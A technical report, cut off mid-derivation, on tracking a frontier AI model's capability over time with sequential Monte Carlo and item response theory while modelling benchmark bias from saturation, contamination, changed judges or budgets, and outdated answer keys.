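# Tracking a Frontier Model's Capability with Sequential Monte Carlo When Benchmark Bias Drifts

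## What is tracked and what a benchmark score records

Sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filtering, is a family of statistical methods for tracking a quantity that changes over time and cannot be observed directly. A computer simulates many possible histories of the quantity, and with each new observation it gives more weight to the histories that explain the observation well and less to the others. Here the quantity is the capability of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, and the observations are the model's benchmark results. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers.

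Suppose a model answers 300 of 500 items correctly in March and 381 in April. Its score has risen from 60% to 76%, which chance alone hardly explains, since the standard error of each score is about two percentage points. The model may have become more capable, but the score may also have risen for another reason, such as items leaking into the training data or a change in the marking. An evaluator who reports the rise has to say how much of it is capability (θ), the unobserved ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, and how much is measurement bias (b), the amount by which the score is higher or lower than capability warrants.

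### The model behind a name, and the best model available

An evaluator who queries a model by name may measure different systems at different times, because companies that sell access through an API (an interface that other programs can call) often keep the name and replace the system behind it. Abraham and Bucknall found in *Silent Updates* (2026) that the name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model it pointed to went through ten documented releases. A provider can also keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), replace a safety classifier or route requests differently. Five of the nine providers in their sample document a way to request a fixed snapshot of a model, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests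 is the one in the published evaluation.

Some of these changes can be detected from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the one-letter prompt "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the next token, a word or piece of a word. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with openly published weights, and 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none over a combined 6.9 years of observation, so the evidence is thinner for closed frontier models. The method also detects any systematic shift in the output, including one caused by new hardware, and does not measure whether the model got better or worse. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may well leave a benchmark score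 unchanged.

Another evaluator may care more about the best model anyone can use than about one product. This evaluator treats each version as fixed, and the frontier moves when a better version comes out. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) takes this approach and places 733 model versions on one scale. Its identifying assumption is that a version's capability does not change, so it counts an alias that points to updated weights as a separate version. Old models tested on new benchmarks link the old and new benchmarks on that scale. For example, GPT-4o of May 2024 has results on 17 benchmarks dating from 2024 to 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, likewise builds long-run series across many models.

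The mathematics depends on whether the target is a single served model or the frontier. The capability of the model served under a fixed name can rise or fall. The frontier falls only if a company withdraws its best model, so a tracker of the frontier should rule out most downward steps and make jumps more likely on release days. The running example below tracks a single served model.

### From items to a latent capability

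Most AI evaluations report only the share of items a model got right. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that this presupposes a theory of capability, usually classical test theory, in which a score is a true score plus random error that averages zero. Item response theory, which developed in educational testing, models the answers to individual items. It posits a latent (unobserved) ability and specifies how the probability of a correct answer depends on it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, set out its two working assumptions. The first is that each item has a response function, a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at every level of ability. The second is local independence, which means that answers to different items are independent given the ability.

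The simplest response function is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here β is the item's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula implies that θ − β is the logarithm of the odds of success, so capability and difficulty share one scale, the logit scale.

Plotted against capability, the chance of success on an item of difficulty 0 follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is 12% at a capability of −2, 27% at −1, 50% at 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3. One more logit of capability therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 7 between 2 and 3. An item of difficulty 2 has the same curve shifted two logits to the right, so a model needs a capability of 2 for a 50% chance of success.

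The answers do not determine where zero lies on this scale, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each probability unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose the zero by convention, for example by setting the difficulty of one benchmark to 0.

Item response theory can be applied to language models with little difficulty. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Among other uses, the fitted models allowed them to detect when the language model behind an API had changed.

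A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and a very strong model still misses a few. The four-parameter logistic model, as given in *Learning meets Assessment* (Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues, 2018), adds a floor c for guessing and a ceiling d for slips. It also has a slope a, which sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The curve runs from c to d, and at its steepest point it climbs by a(d − c)/4 per logit.

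### The running model

A state-space model adds time to this. Its system equation describes how the hidden state moves from one period to the next, and its observation equation describes what a given state is likely to produce. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing*, built one for the reading ability of 1,983 students in a Mississippi school district. In their system equation, a student's ability is the previous ability, plus a growth term that shrinks as ability rises, plus a random step whose variance is proportional to the time since the last test. Their observation equation is a Rasch model with extra terms.

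The tracker for a frontier model has the same skeleton, with a second hidden quantity:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + a random step with variance q_θ

b_t = b_(t−1) + a random step with variance q_b

p_t = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ_t + b_t − β))

k_t ~ Binomial(n, p_t)

Every month, capability and bias each change by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Their sum, relative to the benchmark's difficulty, determines the probability p_t of answering an item correctly. The number of correct answers k_t out of n items then follows a binomial distribution with success probability p_t. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

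| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| θ_t | capability in month t, in logits | hidden |
| b_t | measurement bias in month t, in logits | hidden |
| β | difficulty of the benchmark | 0 |
| a | slope of the curve | 1 |
| c | guessing floor | 0.25 |
| d | ceiling | 0.95 |
| n | number of items | 500 |
| k_t | correct answers in month t | observed |
| q_θ | variance of the monthly capability step | 0.04 (standard deviation 0.2) |
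| q_b | variance of the monthly bias step | 0.01 (standard deviation 0.1) |

Much of the item-response literature, including Deonovic and colleagues, uses b for difficulty, but in the running model β is difficulty and b always means bias. With the values above, March's 300 correct answers correspond to θ + b = 0 and April's 381 to θ + b = 1.

The ceiling d depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, contain errors such as a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. The best model in the paper's comparison still scored 94.2% on the uncorrected set, so a model can get credit for a faulty item. The ceiling therefore has to be estimated from data rather than set at 91.2%, the share of items without errors.

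Both literatures include terms similar to the bias b. Jo and Wilson add systematic shifts to the score equation for an item's phrasing, for settings such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are), and for context such as the system prompt; b combines all such shifts into one number. Wang and colleagues include a daily effect, a temporary shift in all of a student's answers on one day, caused by illness, for example. These daily effects are independent draws around zero, so they average out over many days, whereas the bias in the running model is the sum of its past steps and can drift away from zero and stay there.

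The last two equations contain two simplifications. First, a single curve stands for the whole benchmark, although its items differ in difficulty. If half of them had difficulty −2 and half +2, each with a slope of 1 and neither floor nor ceiling, the average curve would rise at its midpoint only 42% as steeply as the curve of a single item, so a is usually smaller for a benchmark than for its individual items. Second, the binomial distribution treats the answers as independent and equally likely to be correct. Scores vary less than this distribution predicts when the mix of easy and hard items is known, and more when items share a passage or a piece of code. Wang and colleagues added a term for each test to account for the extra variation from shared material.

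### Updating on a score

The prior is the evaluator's belief about the state before a result comes in. The likelihood of a state is the probability of the result given that state. The posterior is the belief after the result, and is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood.

Before a 50-item test, with bias set to zero for now, the evaluator thinks θ is 0 with probability 50%, 0.5 with probability 30% and 1 with probability 20%. Under the illustrative values, these candidates imply success rates of 60%, 69% and 76%. The model gets 36 items right. That result is most probable if θ is 0.5. It is 0.91 times as probable if θ is 1, and 0.24 times as probable if θ is 0. Multiplying the prior by these relative likelihoods and rescaling gives a posterior of 20%, 50% and 30%. The odds that capability is above 0 have risen from even to four to one. The evaluator then widens this posterior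 to account for one month's random step in θ and uses the result as the prior for the next test.

Repeating this procedure each month is called filtering, which estimates the present state from all results so far. Smoothing estimates a past state from the whole record, including later results. If the score of 76% in April fell back to 62% in May, the filtered estimate for April would stay the same because it uses only the results available at the time, while smoothing would lower it. Deciding whether to deploy a model this week requires the filtered estimate, while the smoothed one is better for working out when a model changed. Wang and colleagues support both uses, with retrospective growth curves and on-line predictions that help match reading material to a student.

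A particle filter approximates the posterior by simulation. The Kalman filter would compute it exactly if the hidden state moved linearly and the scores depended on it linearly with normal noise, but the S-shaped curve and the binomial counts violate those conditions.

### Why a moving ability is harder to measure

Truong and colleagues at Stanford divide the field into static measurement, which estimates one number per subject, and dynamic measurement, which estimates a trajectory θ(t). Nearly all AI evaluation is static, with each model tested on a benchmark once, at release. A single test can miss later changes. In their example, the estimated ability of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then dropped to 0.02 with the November version.

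Retesting more often improves the estimate less when capability changes, because old scores become out of date. With the illustrative values, bias held at zero and capability near 0, one test of 500 items estimates θ with a standard error of about 0.13 logits. Twelve monthly tests together would reduce that to 0.04 if θ never moved. If θ takes its monthly steps, the standard error settles at about 0.11, however long testing continues. These figures are this report's own calculations and use a normal approximation. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, spreading a fixed number of items over more dates traced the trajectory in finer detail but made the estimate on each date less precise.

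They divide the dynamic problem into three levels of increasing difficulty. The first is reconstructing a trajectory from dense data, which is largely solved in principle for human learners but hardly ever attempted for AI. The second is forecasting the trajectory. The third is separating real change from measurement artefacts, including benchmark contamination, in which the model has already seen the test items. The bias term b addresses this third level. It can also absorb a problem they discuss separately, in which another AI model marks the answers and that judge changes between tests.

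They suggest state-space models, among other options, for the change between test sessions. They assume this change is fairly smooth, but grant that a major update to an AI model can produce a jump. The running model's normally distributed monthly steps also handle jumps poorly. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a rise of one logit in a month is a five-sigma event, yet the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored mostly stayed the same and then shifted abruptly, about once every fourteen months on average. A mixture of many tiny steps and a few large ones would be more realistic, and a particle filter can accommodate it because the filter only requires a way to simulate the steps.

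Repeated searches, most recently in December 2026, found no published particle filter that tracks a frontier model's capability through its benchmark scores. Particle filters are used with language models for a different purpose. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), a particle is a partly written solution to a mathematics problem, and a reward model selects which solutions to continue. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes the same use. The closest published work to the tracker is on dynamic item response models for human learners. Wang and colleagues fitted theirs by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method that makes repeated passes through the data.

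## How saturation, contamination and scoring changes bias the scores

The running model changes measurement bias by a small random step every month, as likely up as down, but benchmark bias seldom changes that way. A benchmark saturates when models get close to its maximum score, after which further progress barely moves the score. Contamination mostly pushes scores up. A new judge, a larger token budget or a corrected answer key can move a score in either direction from one day to the next. If a tracker models all these effects with one symmetric step, its capability estimate will absorb some of the bias.

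### Saturation

What a score reveals about capability depends on how far the expected score moves when capability moves. If p(θ) is the expected share of correct answers, the standard error of a capability estimate from n items is approximately

SE(θ) = √(p(1 − p) / n) / p′(θ)

The numerator is the chance variation in the score, and p′(θ) is the slope of the response curve at θ. On the plain logistic curve, with a = 1 and no floor or ceiling, p′(θ) equals p(1 − p), so the standard error becomes 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). The table gives this standard error for a benchmark of 500 items. Its last column shows the share of a surprise in the score (measured in logits) that the tracker passes on to its capability estimate in the same month, using the running model's monthly capability steps and holding bias at zero.

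| Score | Standard error in logits | Items needed for a standard error of 0.09 | Share of a surprise passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 500 | 85% |
| 94% | 0.19 | about 2,200 | 64% |
| 99% | 0.45 | about 12,600 | 36% |

Near the top of the score range, the estimate becomes less precise and slower to respond. At 99%, a real gain of one logit raises the estimate by about a third of a logit in the first month. The running model already captures this because its observation equation includes the curve, so it needs no separate bias term for the loss of information.

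A benchmark can saturate quickly. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score for 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. The first three of the benchmark's four tiers contain 290 private problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). If both scores refer to those problems, the score's standard error doubled from 0.12 to 0.25 logits in under a year.

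Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. Their index is computed from the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error, and it approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 benchmarks. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, which is consistent with the formula above.

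The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues account for benchmark size. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root, which treats a 500-item benchmark as if it had 22 items and raises the standard error of a 90% score from 1.3 to 6.3 percentage points. With the actual number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation category, although their order hardly changes (rank correlation 0.92). The evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated is therefore stronger than the evidence that nearly half are saturated.

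Keeping the questions secret does not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of theirs were private. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested nearly 60 models over 30 months, each on 1,000 questions drawn afresh from a bank of 220,000 university exam questions. They found that the leading models levelled off at around 90%, and they attribute the plateau to limits in the models' knowledge. Faulty questions or a strict judge could produce the same plateau, and the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

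#### When a ceiling turns into bias

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items have a wrong answer key, so that the true ceiling is 95%, and a model gets 98% of the sound items right. Its score is 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%. An evaluator who assumes a ceiling of 100% would estimate 2.60 logits, but the model's performance on sound items corresponds to 3.89. The error grows as the model improves, from 0.42 logits when it gets 90% of the sound items right to 1.29 at 98% and 1.83 at 99%. A model that improves from 90% to 98% gains 1.69 logits, but this evaluator would report less than half of that.

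Setting d to 0.95 removes the bias but leaves the capability estimate imprecise. Even with the ceiling known exactly, the standard error for this model is 0.61 logits on 500 items. An error of one percentage point in the ceiling matters almost as much. The same score of 93.1% implies a capability of 3.47 if the ceiling is 96% and 4.64 if it is 94%.

Real ceilings are at least this uncertain, and other well-known benchmarks besides GSM8K have faulty items. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in 2026, which raised scores and left rankings broadly similar. If one in seven of those errors had made a problem impossible to get right, the old version would have had a ceiling of 94%.

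The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real bug and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws, such as tests that require a function name not given in the task. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no correct fix could pass the tests for these tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

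Over the preceding six months the best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%. This is a gain of 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.25 logits if it is 83.6%. The ceiling may therefore explain an apparent slowdown. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so models may solve some of them, and the true ceiling is probably somewhat higher than 83.6%.

#### Evidence that precision improves at the frontier

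Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted one capability scale to 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks and found that the capability estimates were more precise for stronger models. The median standard error fell from 0.187 in the weakest fifth of the models to 0.084 in the strongest fifth. He had expected saturation to make the estimates least precise for the strongest models. Their estimates were more precise mainly because laboratories and leaderboards run the newest models on more benchmarks, including harder ones.

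This is a good argument for tracking capability with several benchmarks, but it does not show that a single benchmark keeps its precision as scores rise. Zhu's model also assumes the same random scatter, 0.449 logits, around every score, whether 50% or 99%. His standard errors therefore cannot directly reflect the loss of information calculated above, and are probably too small for models that score near the top of their benchmarks.

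### Contamination

Contamination can happen without anyone copying a test into the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes several routes. The training data may include the items and their labels, or only the public documents from which someone wrote the items. A question that asks a model to predict a discovery tests memory once the training data include that discovery, even if the question is new. Items can also be new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning. The paper argues that this last route leaves no inflation to detect, because it changes what the score measures.

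The timing of contamination matters most for tracking. A fixed model cannot become more contaminated, so this part of the bias stays constant until the provider replaces or retrains the model. Later versions are usually trained on more recent data, where a public benchmark and discussions of it are more common, so the bias tends to step up with new versions. Contamination bias can also differ greatly between developers' models on the same day.

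It is easier to show that a model has seen benchmark material than to measure how this affected its score. OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to extract SWE-bench Verified material from each of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. An experiment cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) found that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time in projects outside the benchmark. The second figure shows how often a model can infer the right file without having seen the benchmark.

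Two rough estimates show how much contamination could raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. The first uses 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning cited release notes that named a parameter missing from the task description. If a model with a score of 80% had failed all 31, its score would have been 73.8%, or 0.35 logits lower. For the second estimate, *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it classified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten best submissions. They fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, which would lower a score of 75% to 66%, or by 0.43 logits. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark with harder tasks, the relative fall was up to 55.9%. Neither estimate isolates the effect of contamination, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 tasks through skill, and the tasks that BenchChecker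 removed may have been easier for other reasons.

#### Which items leak

The bias in logits depends on which items leak. Suppose a model memorises the answers to 5% of the items, chosen at random. A model that would have scored 20% then scores 24%, a bias of 0.23 logits. A model that would have scored 90% rises only to 90.5%, a bias of 0.06 logits, because it would have answered most of the leaked items correctly anyway. But if the leaked items all come from the 10% that the stronger model would have failed, its score rises to 95%, a bias of 0.75 logits.

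*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items leak more than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and these circulate less widely. BenchChecker's results seem to conflict with this. On SWE-bench Verified, all ten submissions lost more than 20% of their score on tasks that take a person one to four hours, and less than 10% on shorter tasks. Both can be true if easy items leak more often but each leak matters more on a hard item. SWE-bench also draws all its tasks, easy and hard, from public code. For a frontier model, leaks of hard items are the greater concern because they change the result.

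#### Comparisons with unseen tests

The obvious way to measure contamination is to compare a model's scores on a public benchmark with its scores on questions it cannot have seen. Published comparisons show that this is hard to do well.

Zhang and colleagues compared their private question bank with two public Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and AGIEval. They removed parts of 1,000 questions from each source and gave models three attempts to fill the gaps. DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 questions from C-Eval and 80 from the private bank, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 224 and 179. Both models' completion rates were about 5 percentage points higher on C-Eval. However, o3-mini completed fewer public questions than private ones (45 against 75), and the models completed many private questions, which suggests that they can often guess the missing text.

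They also link contamination to distorted rankings. Of the fifteen pairs among six models, C-Eval reversed the private test's order for four (26.7%). Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro gained most from C-Eval, and the paper describes them as the models with the most completions. Its counts do not quite support this, since DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao but ranked lower on C-Eval than on the private test. The team has since published the whole question bank, so later models may have trained on it.

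*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ArxivRoll, which uses each private test once and then releases it. Every six months, a program turns recent scientific preprints into new questions that require the model to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose the right continuation. The paper's gap score is based on the difference between public and private results divided by their average. This is calculated once for matched pairs of benchmarks and once for unmatched ones, and the two values are added. The total ranged from 0.48 to 1.41 across 14 models. If both parts contribute equally, public scores were 1.3 to 2.1 times as high as private ones.

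Contamination probably explains only part of that gap. Putting sentences in order is a different skill from answering a mathematics question, and the private tests may be harder. Some results look like formatting failures. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, and Phi-4-Reasoning, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, got about 2% on the ordering task, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen3-14B got about 5% and the smaller Qwen3-8B about 30%. For these reasons, an evaluator should not convert these gaps into logits of bias.

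Scores can differ between the public and held-out parts of a new benchmark even without contamination. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 held-out ones. Across 28 models, scores were on average 3.8 percentage points lower on the public items, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.3. Contamination would have made them higher, so the public items are probably just harder. If they had been easier by a similar amount, the difference could easily have been mistaken for contamination.

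Planted leaks provide a firmer check because the researcher knows which models trained on the leaked questions. *CleanScore* (2026) estimated an advantage on the public form of a benchmark of +0.187 for models that had trained on the leaked test and −0.012 for models that had trained only on the legitimate training questions. When the leak was a paraphrased version of the test, the corrected estimate was −0.091. The method can therefore detect a leak of the original wording but miss a paraphrased leak, or even give its effect the wrong sign.

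These biases can greatly distort a long-run series even when they barely change the ranking of models. Zhu tested nine of the ten older benchmarks that link the generations of models on his scale, and six behaved differently for models released in different years. This is consistent with contamination, though cohorts of models differ in other ways too. Removing the six left the ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in the price of AI at constant capability dropped from 0.89 to 0.38 in logs when Zhu used his point estimates of capability. A tracker, like the price index, uses the distances between scores, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

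#### A term that mostly grows

A suitable rule for a single served model is

g_t = g_(t−1) + V_t · e_t, with e_t ≥ 0

where g_t is the contamination part of the bias. V_t is 1 in a month when the provider switches to a newly trained version and 0 otherwise. The amount e_t could follow an exponential distribution, which makes small increases common and large ones rare. With a mean of 0.15 logits, one new version in ten would add more than 0.35, the rough figure for SWE-bench Verified. Where the evaluator cannot see when versions change, V_t becomes random, with a small probability of being 1.

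The rule needs an exception for developers who filter a benchmark out of their training data, since the next version may then have less bias. A small probability that g_t returns to zero would cover this. A tracker of the frontier moves from one company's model to another's, so g_t should not accumulate there. Each version needs its own value, with a mean that rises with the time between the benchmark's publication and the model's training cutoff.

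### Scoring changes

#### Judges

When another AI model marks the answers, replacing it can change the score of a model that has not changed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) held the answers fixed and compared eight judges on four datasets with human labels. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion version raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, from 0.463, which is no better than chance, to 0.617. Between successive releases of MiniMax models, accuracy on paired comparisons changed by at most 0.022, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

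That is only partly reassuring, because two judges can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If a judge that favours short answers replaces one that favours long answers, a model that writes long answers would lose points. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges Yang and colleagues tested, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

The additive bias b in the running model also covers only the simplest kind of switch. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds, from 14,882 judge calls, that a new judge can independently change the origin of the scale, the direction of a criterion and the ability to tell answers apart. A shift in origin is a step in b. A judge that is worse at telling answers apart flattens the response curve, so the model needs a lower slope a. If the new judge ranks the answers differently, no conversion formula recovers the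 old scores, and the paper recommends rescoring.

Judge errors can also drift even when the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a fixed judge can lose agreement with human evaluators when the cases it sees change. Even on a fixed benchmark, the answers change as models develop new styles, so a judge tuned on older answers may slowly become less reliable. The running model's small monthly steps remain a reasonable description of this gradual drift.

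#### Budgets and harnesses

A harness is the software that runs a test. It gives the model its tools, counts its attempts and stops it when the token budget runs out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six frontier models on five benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones. The table gives the average gain from the extra tokens and, separately, the gain from letting a model submit repeatedly rather than once.

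| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Gain from resubmission (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

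SWE-Bench Pro scores barely change with the larger budget but rise sharply with resubmission, so varying one setting is not enough to show that a benchmark is robust. Some of the resubmission gain comes from the scoring, because a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, and in half of the runs the model was told whether it was right. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models. Still, a gain of 11.7 points from a starting score of 50% is a step of 0.48 logits, nearly five times the standard deviation of the running model's monthly bias step.

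The same change of settings can affect two models differently. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), moving from a low to a high reasoning budget raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on 161 general tasks from 32.3% to 55.9%, or almost one logit. GPT-5.4's score stayed within 3.7 points across all budgets. The step measured on one model is therefore not a safe estimate of the step for another.

Keeping the budget fixed can still bias the scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks. A small fixed budget therefore understates each new generation's capability by more than the last. This negative bias grows even when the scoring doesn't change, so it is easy to mistake for slowing progress.

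#### Answer keys

Some benchmark answers become outdated. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the example of a benchmark from 2023 that still lists China as the most populous country. They took the time-sensitive questions from five factuality benchmarks, searched the web for current answers and compared these with the answer keys. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the keys no longer matched. The old keys marked a model's up-to-date answer wrong on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. A manual check found that the search was about 90% accurate, so some of the mismatches are search errors.

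These percentages apply only to time-sensitive questions. If such questions made up a fifth of a benchmark, the worst figure would lower a model's score by about five percentage points. The loss grows gradually as facts change and tends to be largest for models with recent knowledge. The running model represents it as a ceiling d that slowly falls.

When someone corrects errors in the answer key, the score jumps back. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath caused such a jump, which an evaluator can measure because Epoch AI has rescored some notable models on the new version. Attempts to deal with contamination can also cause jumps. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for memorised problems when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores. This probably makes the new scores better measures of capability, but they are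 no longer comparable with scores on the full sets.

#### A term that jumps

For changes of judge, harness or key, a better rule than a small monthly step is

s_t = s_(t−1) + J_t · u_t

where s_t is the scoring part of the bias, J_t is 1 with a small probability λ and 0 otherwise, and u_t comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. With λ = 0.04 and τ = 0.5 logits, the variance per month is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, the same as in the running model. The behaviour is quite different. A shift of more than half a logit in one month has a probability of about 1.3% under the jump rule and less than one in a million under the running model's normal steps. When such a shift does occur, a tracker with only normal steps has to explain it as a change in capability, whose steps are larger, or spread it over many months. In a particle filter, nearly all the weight may also collapse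 onto a few extreme particles.

Many scoring changes have a known date because the evaluator made them. J_t should then be 1 in that month, and τ can reflect what is known about the change, with a small value for a minor judge update and perhaps half a logit for a tenfold increase in the token budget. J_t should stay random for silent changes by an outside provider, because an unannounced judge update can look exactly like a change in the model under test (*Who Drifted*, 2026).

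### The revised model

With these terms, the bias becomes b_t = g_t + s_t, and the expected score is

p_t = c + (d_t − c) · σ(a(θ_t + g_t + s_t − β))

The ceiling now has a time index because answer keys go out of date and people correct them. Small normally distributed steps can stay in s_t to account for slow judge drift.

| Process | Usual effect on the score | Shape over time | Transition rule |
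|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Less information; reads low if the evaluator sets the ceiling too high | Grows as capability approaches the ceiling | No bias step; the response curve reduces the information, and d < 1 is estimated from data |
| Contamination | Upward, specific to a model | Rises at newly trained versions, constant in between | One-sided growth: g_t = g_(t−1) + V_t · e_t, with e_t ≥ 0 and a small chance of a reset |
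| Changed judge, harness or budget | Either direction, sometimes specific to a model | Sudden step, then constant | Rare jumps: s_t = s_(t−1) + J_t · u_t, with J_t = 1 on known dates |
| Ageing answer key | Downward | Slow decline, then a jump at a repair | d_t falls in small steps and resets when someone corrects the key |

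## Why scores alone cannot separate capability from bias

The revised model lets each kind of bias change over time in its own way, but capability and bias still enter the response curve only through their sum, θ + b. A tracker can therefore separate the two only through its assumptions about how each changes. Numerical results below without a named source are calculations from the illustrative values, not published findings.

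### The unidentified direction

March's 300 correct answers out of 500 fit best if θ + b = 0. That could mean a capability of 0 and no bias, a capability of −1 and a bias of 1, or a capability of 0.5 and a bias of −0.5. All three imply a success rate of 60%, so the result is exactly as probable under each of them. More generally, for any number h,

σ(a((θ + h) + (b − h) − β)) = σ(a(θ + b − β))

Raising capability and lowering bias by the same amount leaves every expected score the same, so scores alone cannot identify a change in this direction. On a chart with capability on one axis and bias on the other, the likelihood is a ridge along a diagonal line. A larger test narrows the ridge without shortening it, which means it gives a more precise estimate of the sum of capability and bias but not of how that sum divides between them.

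Choosing a zero for the logit scale does not remove this freedom, because the bias can change every month and a zero chosen in March does not determine the bias in April.

In control theory, a hidden state is observable if a run of noise-free measurements is enough to work out where the state started. Let A be the matrix that carries the state from one month to the next, and H the row that turns the state into a measurement. The rows H, HA, HA² and so on show how each month's measurement depends on the starting state. Recovering two unknowns requires two independent rows, so the matrix formed by these rows must have rank two.

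For two random walks, A leaves capability and bias where they are, because their steps average zero. The measurement adds them together, so H = (1, 1). The first two months give

(1, 1)
(1, 1)

The second row repeats the first, so the rank is one. Every further month adds another copy.

Some unknown constants pass such a check. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) gives a rank test for a constant fault that acts on a drone's motion. The equivalent here would be an unknown constant added to capability every month, with no bias in the measurement. The rows are then (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have rank two. An evaluator can therefore learn from scores how fast θ + b is growing, but not whether the growth comes from capability or from bias.

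### What the exact posterior does

Suppose the benchmark had unlimited items, so that the evaluator saw z = θ + b without noise. Suppose also that the evaluator knew the starting bias, and therefore the starting capability. Each month the evaluator would see the change Δz = Δθ + Δb and would have to divide it between capability and bias.

Both steps are independent and normal with mean zero. The covariance of Δθ with Δz is q_θ, and the variance of Δz is q_θ + q_b. The standard formula for one normal variable given another then yields

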